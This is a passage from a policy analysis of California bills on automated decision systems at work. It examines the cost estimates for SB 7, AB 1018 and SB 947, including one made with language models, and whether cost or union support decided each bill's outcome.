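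Some omissions lower the estimate instead. Encina left out appeals over discipline and dismissal. It also says it excluded small firms from the total, but it did so in only two of its three calculations. The third, its count of people eligible for bonuses, covers employers of every size. Because the estimate has errors in both directions, there is no good reason to call it "decidedly conservative", as CalChamber did.

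The legislature's figures for SB 7 are far smaller than CalChamber's $1 billion because they cover only public bodies. The committee's staff didn't know how many state agencies used such systems, so they gave an illustration in which ten agencies hiring two people each would cost $3 million a year. Local governments, the courts and the state's lawyers would have had costs too. The $3 million and the $1 billion cover different employers, so the gap between them isn't evidence that either side made a huge mistake.

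By 9 July, amendments to the bill had limited workers' appeals to decisions on discipline, dismissal or deactivation (losing access to an app that supplies their work). None of the appeals in Encina's calculation were still allowed. CalChamber had written that the amendments of 19 June were unlikely to affect the cost.

SB 7 passed both chambers in September 2025, by 45–17 and 28–9, according to California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October without citing the $1 billion figure. California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes his veto message, which criticised "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses "using even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to limits on the use of customer ratings, because he thought the ratings could help employers reward good workers. According to Mintz's *Newsom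 Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), he said the privacy agency's coming rules already partly covered some of these uses.

### The language-model estimate for AB 1018

AB 1018 was much broader than SB 7. Rinehart estimated that it would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. He used Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to predict the hours of work required under the July 2025 version of the bill and to choose an hourly wage. He then multiplied the hours by the wage and discounted ten years of costs to a present value.

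The results range from $620,000 to $8.3 million, a thirteenfold spread. Part of the spread comes from different wage assumptions, since Gemini used $150 to $250 an hour and Grok used $65 to $70. Even if the models had agreed, that would have been weak evidence, because they may have been trained on the same articles about compliance costs and none had measured anything.

When Rinehart compared the models' predictions with earlier official estimates, the predictions were usually close for the first year but much higher for later years. He suspects that the official estimates are too low. He may be right, but later years make up most of a ten-year total, so the total depends mostly on the predictions that have not matched other estimates.

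He also lists a right to opt out of automated decisions among the bill's duties, though CalChamber, in its letter on the same version, welcomes the deletion of that right. He presents the total as the cost of human oversight, but the most detailed breakdown he gives, from Grok, divides the hours among data scientists, compliance officers, lawyers and administrators, with no separate line for the people who would hear appeals.

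The economy-wide figure is even harder to believe. Rinehart multiplied the cost per firm by the number of businesses in each affected industry and got a total that could reach trillions of dollars, even with only 5% of firms complying. He warns that it is certain to be too high. If only the 52,326 firms under California's privacy law each spent $2 million to $6 million over ten years, the total would be $105 billion to $314 billion. The state's ten-year estimate for its original privacy package, including yearly cybersecurity audits, was $9.7 billion. The two totals cover different duties, but that probably doesn't explain why one is 11 to 32 times the other.

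The California Senate's appropriations staff estimated that AB 1018 could cost public agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report* lists audits, staffing, training, notices, appeals and legal enforcement among the expenses. University of California Health expected to spend $42 million at the start and $24 million a year. The State Water Board expected to spend millions a year, partly because it feared the bill's definition covered Excel workbooks.

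Most of the total probably came from the courts. The Judicial Council of California, which runs them, put its own costs at $200 million to $300 million a year in its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025) and asked senators to vote no unless they exempted the judicial branch. The alert doesn't give the number of cases or hours behind this estimate. It also warns that, without funding, courts might stop using automated tools, which would create between $120 million and just over $200 million in additional work. If courts could stop using the tools, the lower of these costs would be the sensible estimate, because they could choose the cheaper option. But they couldn't stop using all of them, since state law requires courts to use a particular risk assessment for sex offenders.

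Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, told CalMatters that the estimates surprised her because the outlet's earlier reporting had found little use of such systems in state government, according to *California lawmakers weigh AI workplace bills amid cost concerns*. The Water Board's remark about spreadsheets suggests that, as with SB 1248, agencies based their estimates on a much broader definition than the one used for the state's inventory, which listed no systems.

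Supporters answered with examples of harm and lists of protections but offered no competing cost estimate. EPIC's *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) emphasises that companies would have to test their systems, tell people about their use and explain the results. Nobody gave legislators an estimate of how many wrong decisions the appeals would correct.

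The bill passed the Assembly 50–16 and got through the appropriations committees of both chambers, but Bauer-Kahan paused it in September 2025. StateScoop (2025) reported that her office attributed the pause to "additional stakeholder engagement and productive conversations with the Governor's office".

The bill came back in August 2026 in a much lighter form. The amendments removed the impact assessments and outside audits, tied appeals to adverse outcomes, and extended the deadline for some notices from five days to 30, according to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). The council still opposed the bill. FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* lists no Senate vote after the bill's last step on 30 August. The two-year session has since ended (Alajaji, 2026, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*), so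 any new attempt needs a new bill.

### The narrower law that passed

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, followed it with SB 947 in 2026. The new bill dropped SB 7's notices before use and its limits on customer ratings, the two provisions Newsom had criticized most directly. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the law as ensuring that "real people review automated employment actions".

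It is less clear how much review the bill requires. The June version required an independent investigation whenever an employer relied primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss someone. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires a person to "corroborate" the decision and lets them use the same data as the system. The Assembly committee's analysis describes delivery vans with AI cameras that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who checked only the camera's incident log could corroborate all of those penalties. Interviewing the driver would catch the mistake, but the law makes interviews optional.

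The final law also covers only employees, while the June version included independent contractors such as app drivers. The final law provides no right of appeal. The May version required the Labor Commissioner to enforce it and let workers sue for damages; the enacted text provides that the commissioner "may" enforce it and omits the workers' right to sue. The act contains no appropriation, although legislators could still provide money in the annual budget.

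No published estimate compares the cost of investigating an AI decision with the cost of corroborating it. If an investigation takes six hours, Encina's figure for an appeal, and corroboration is a quick look of ten minutes, investigating could cost 36 times as much.

### Testing the causal claim

If official cost estimates decided the fate of these bills, the expensive ones should have failed and the cheap ones passed.

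| Bill | Official public cost | Position of major unions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 7 (2025) | At least $603,000 for the Labor Commissioner, plus unknown costs to other public bodies | Sponsors | Passed; governor vetoed it |
| AB 1018 (2025–26) | Hundreds of millions a year | SEIU California a sponsor | Passed both appropriations committees; no final Senate vote |
| SB 1248 (2026) | $5.9 million a year, plus unknown review costs | Opposed | Appropriations committee held it |
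| SB 947 (2026) | At least millions a year for enforcement | Sponsors | Governor signed it |

The outcomes don't follow the cost estimates, since the appropriations committees passed the most expensive of the four bills. On 14 May 2026 the Senate committee held SB 1248 and advanced SB 947, although the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) put the yearly cost of enforcement alone in the millions of dollars. The committee amended SB 947 that day without changing the estimate. Newsom then signed a bill with a higher minimum enforcement cost than the one he had vetoed.

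Union support fits the committee votes better. Melhado's *In California, labor and lawmakers at odds over guardrails* reports that three major labour organisations opposed SB 1248. SEIU California complained of too little consultation and feared that the bill could interfere with imminent contract talks for state workers. Cost may still have mattered, because the state would have paid for nearly everything in SB 1248, while private employers would bear much of the cost of SB 947. Four bills are too few to separate the effect of union support from that of cost.

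Unions had sponsored SB 7 as well, so their support can't by itself explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other. One explanation is that the bill he signed was narrower. Another is politics. Johnson (2026) writes in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that labour leaders told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills, seven of which he signed, would affect their support if he ran for president.

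The evidence that costs changed the wording of bills is stronger. Bauer-Kahan said she wanted to address the cost concerns without gutting AB 1018. The version of 28 August 2026 excludes spreadsheets by name, apparently in direct response to the Water Board. The bill also no longer lists criminal justice decisions, which it had partly covered the year before, and this change removed much of what had worried the courts. It also dropped the outside audits that agencies and businesses had complained about. SB 7 dropped appeals over promotions and bonuses within six weeks of Encina's study.

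Even so, a matching date isn't proof, because employers had several objections to SB 7 at the time. CalChamber Alert's *Bill Limiting Workplace Automation Tech Moves* (2025) reports that at a hearing on 25 June 2025 they accepted that there should be "a human in the loop" but objected to the bill's definitions, notices, appeals and coverage of contractors. Some of these objections are hard to separate from cost. A vague definition raises the number of organisations in the formula, so the Water Board's complaint about vagueness and its multimillion-dollar estimate express the same objection.

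Fear of lawsuits is a more independent explanation. AB 1018 allowed penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and CalChamber warned that a business could face them for a mistake that harmed nobody. Neither Encina nor Rinehart included litigation in their totals. If businesses feared lawsuits most, the published figures measured the wrong cost, and cheaper compliance would not have satisfied them. That would help explain why the Orange County Business Council still opposed AB 1018 after the audits were removed.

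Federal pressure was also strong when Bauer-Kahan paused the bill. LAist points out that President Trump had called for deregulating AI at the state level that July, and that Congress had tried and failed to block state AI laws. Federal pressure is a weaker explanation for what happened a year later, when Newsom mocked the White House while announcing that he had signed SB 947.

Elsewhere, the stated reasons vary. CalMatters (2025) cites California's narrowed ADMT rules as a case of cost stalling regulation, but also reports that legislators, business groups and Newsom put pressure on the agency. In Colorado, legislators replaced the 2024 act after arguments about money, a lawsuit and disputes over the law's scope. The European Commission justified delaying its high-risk rules mainly on the grounds that technical standards were missing, and it based its estimate of the saving on the same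 problem.

A better test would compare many bills just above and just below a fixed cost threshold, such as Louisiana's $100,000. A bill estimated at $95,000 and one at $105,000 probably differ little, except that the second must go to another committee. If bills just above the threshold failed or lost provisions more often, the extra committee step would be the likely cause. A researcher would first have to check for an unusual number of estimates just below $100,000, which would suggest that sponsors or agencies were adjusting them to avoid that step.

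### Duties that protect nobody

Businesses argue that a cost estimate serves its purpose when it leads a government to drop a useless duty. In its letter on AB 1018, CalChamber asks whether an automated decision system would include an employer's calendar that determined when someone could have an interview, or software that routes phone calls in a medical centre. Notices and appeals for such tools would take up staff time and correct almost nothing. CalChamber adds that discrimination is already illegal whether a person or a program is responsible, that software can leave a clearer record than a manager's private judgement, and that heavy duties could push firms back to human decisions, which have their own biases.

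The argument is convincing for the calendar, and legislators acted on it in SB 947 by dropping the notices about harmless tools while keeping a human check on dismissals. It is less convincing against appeals. Suppose a system refuses someone because it has matched her to another person's record. Discrimination law is little help to her if the error has nothing to do with a protected characteristic such as race or sex. She needs a person to look at the file and correct it.

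Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of the benefit as well as the cost. Under Encina's assumptions, one appeal costs $729 to $1,458. If one appeal in ten corrected a wrong decision, each correction would cost about $7,300 to $14,600. That is plainly too much for a dispute over a $500 bonus. But a worker earning $50,000 a year who was wrongly dismissed would lose that much pay in about two to three and a half months, so an appeal against dismissal could easily be worth its cost.

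The July 2025 version of SB 7 kept appeals for discipline and dismissal but dropped those for promotions and bonuses. SB 947 replaced the remaining appeals with a check before the decision takes effect. An early check can spare a worker weeks without pay, but the reviewer makes it before hearing from the worker.
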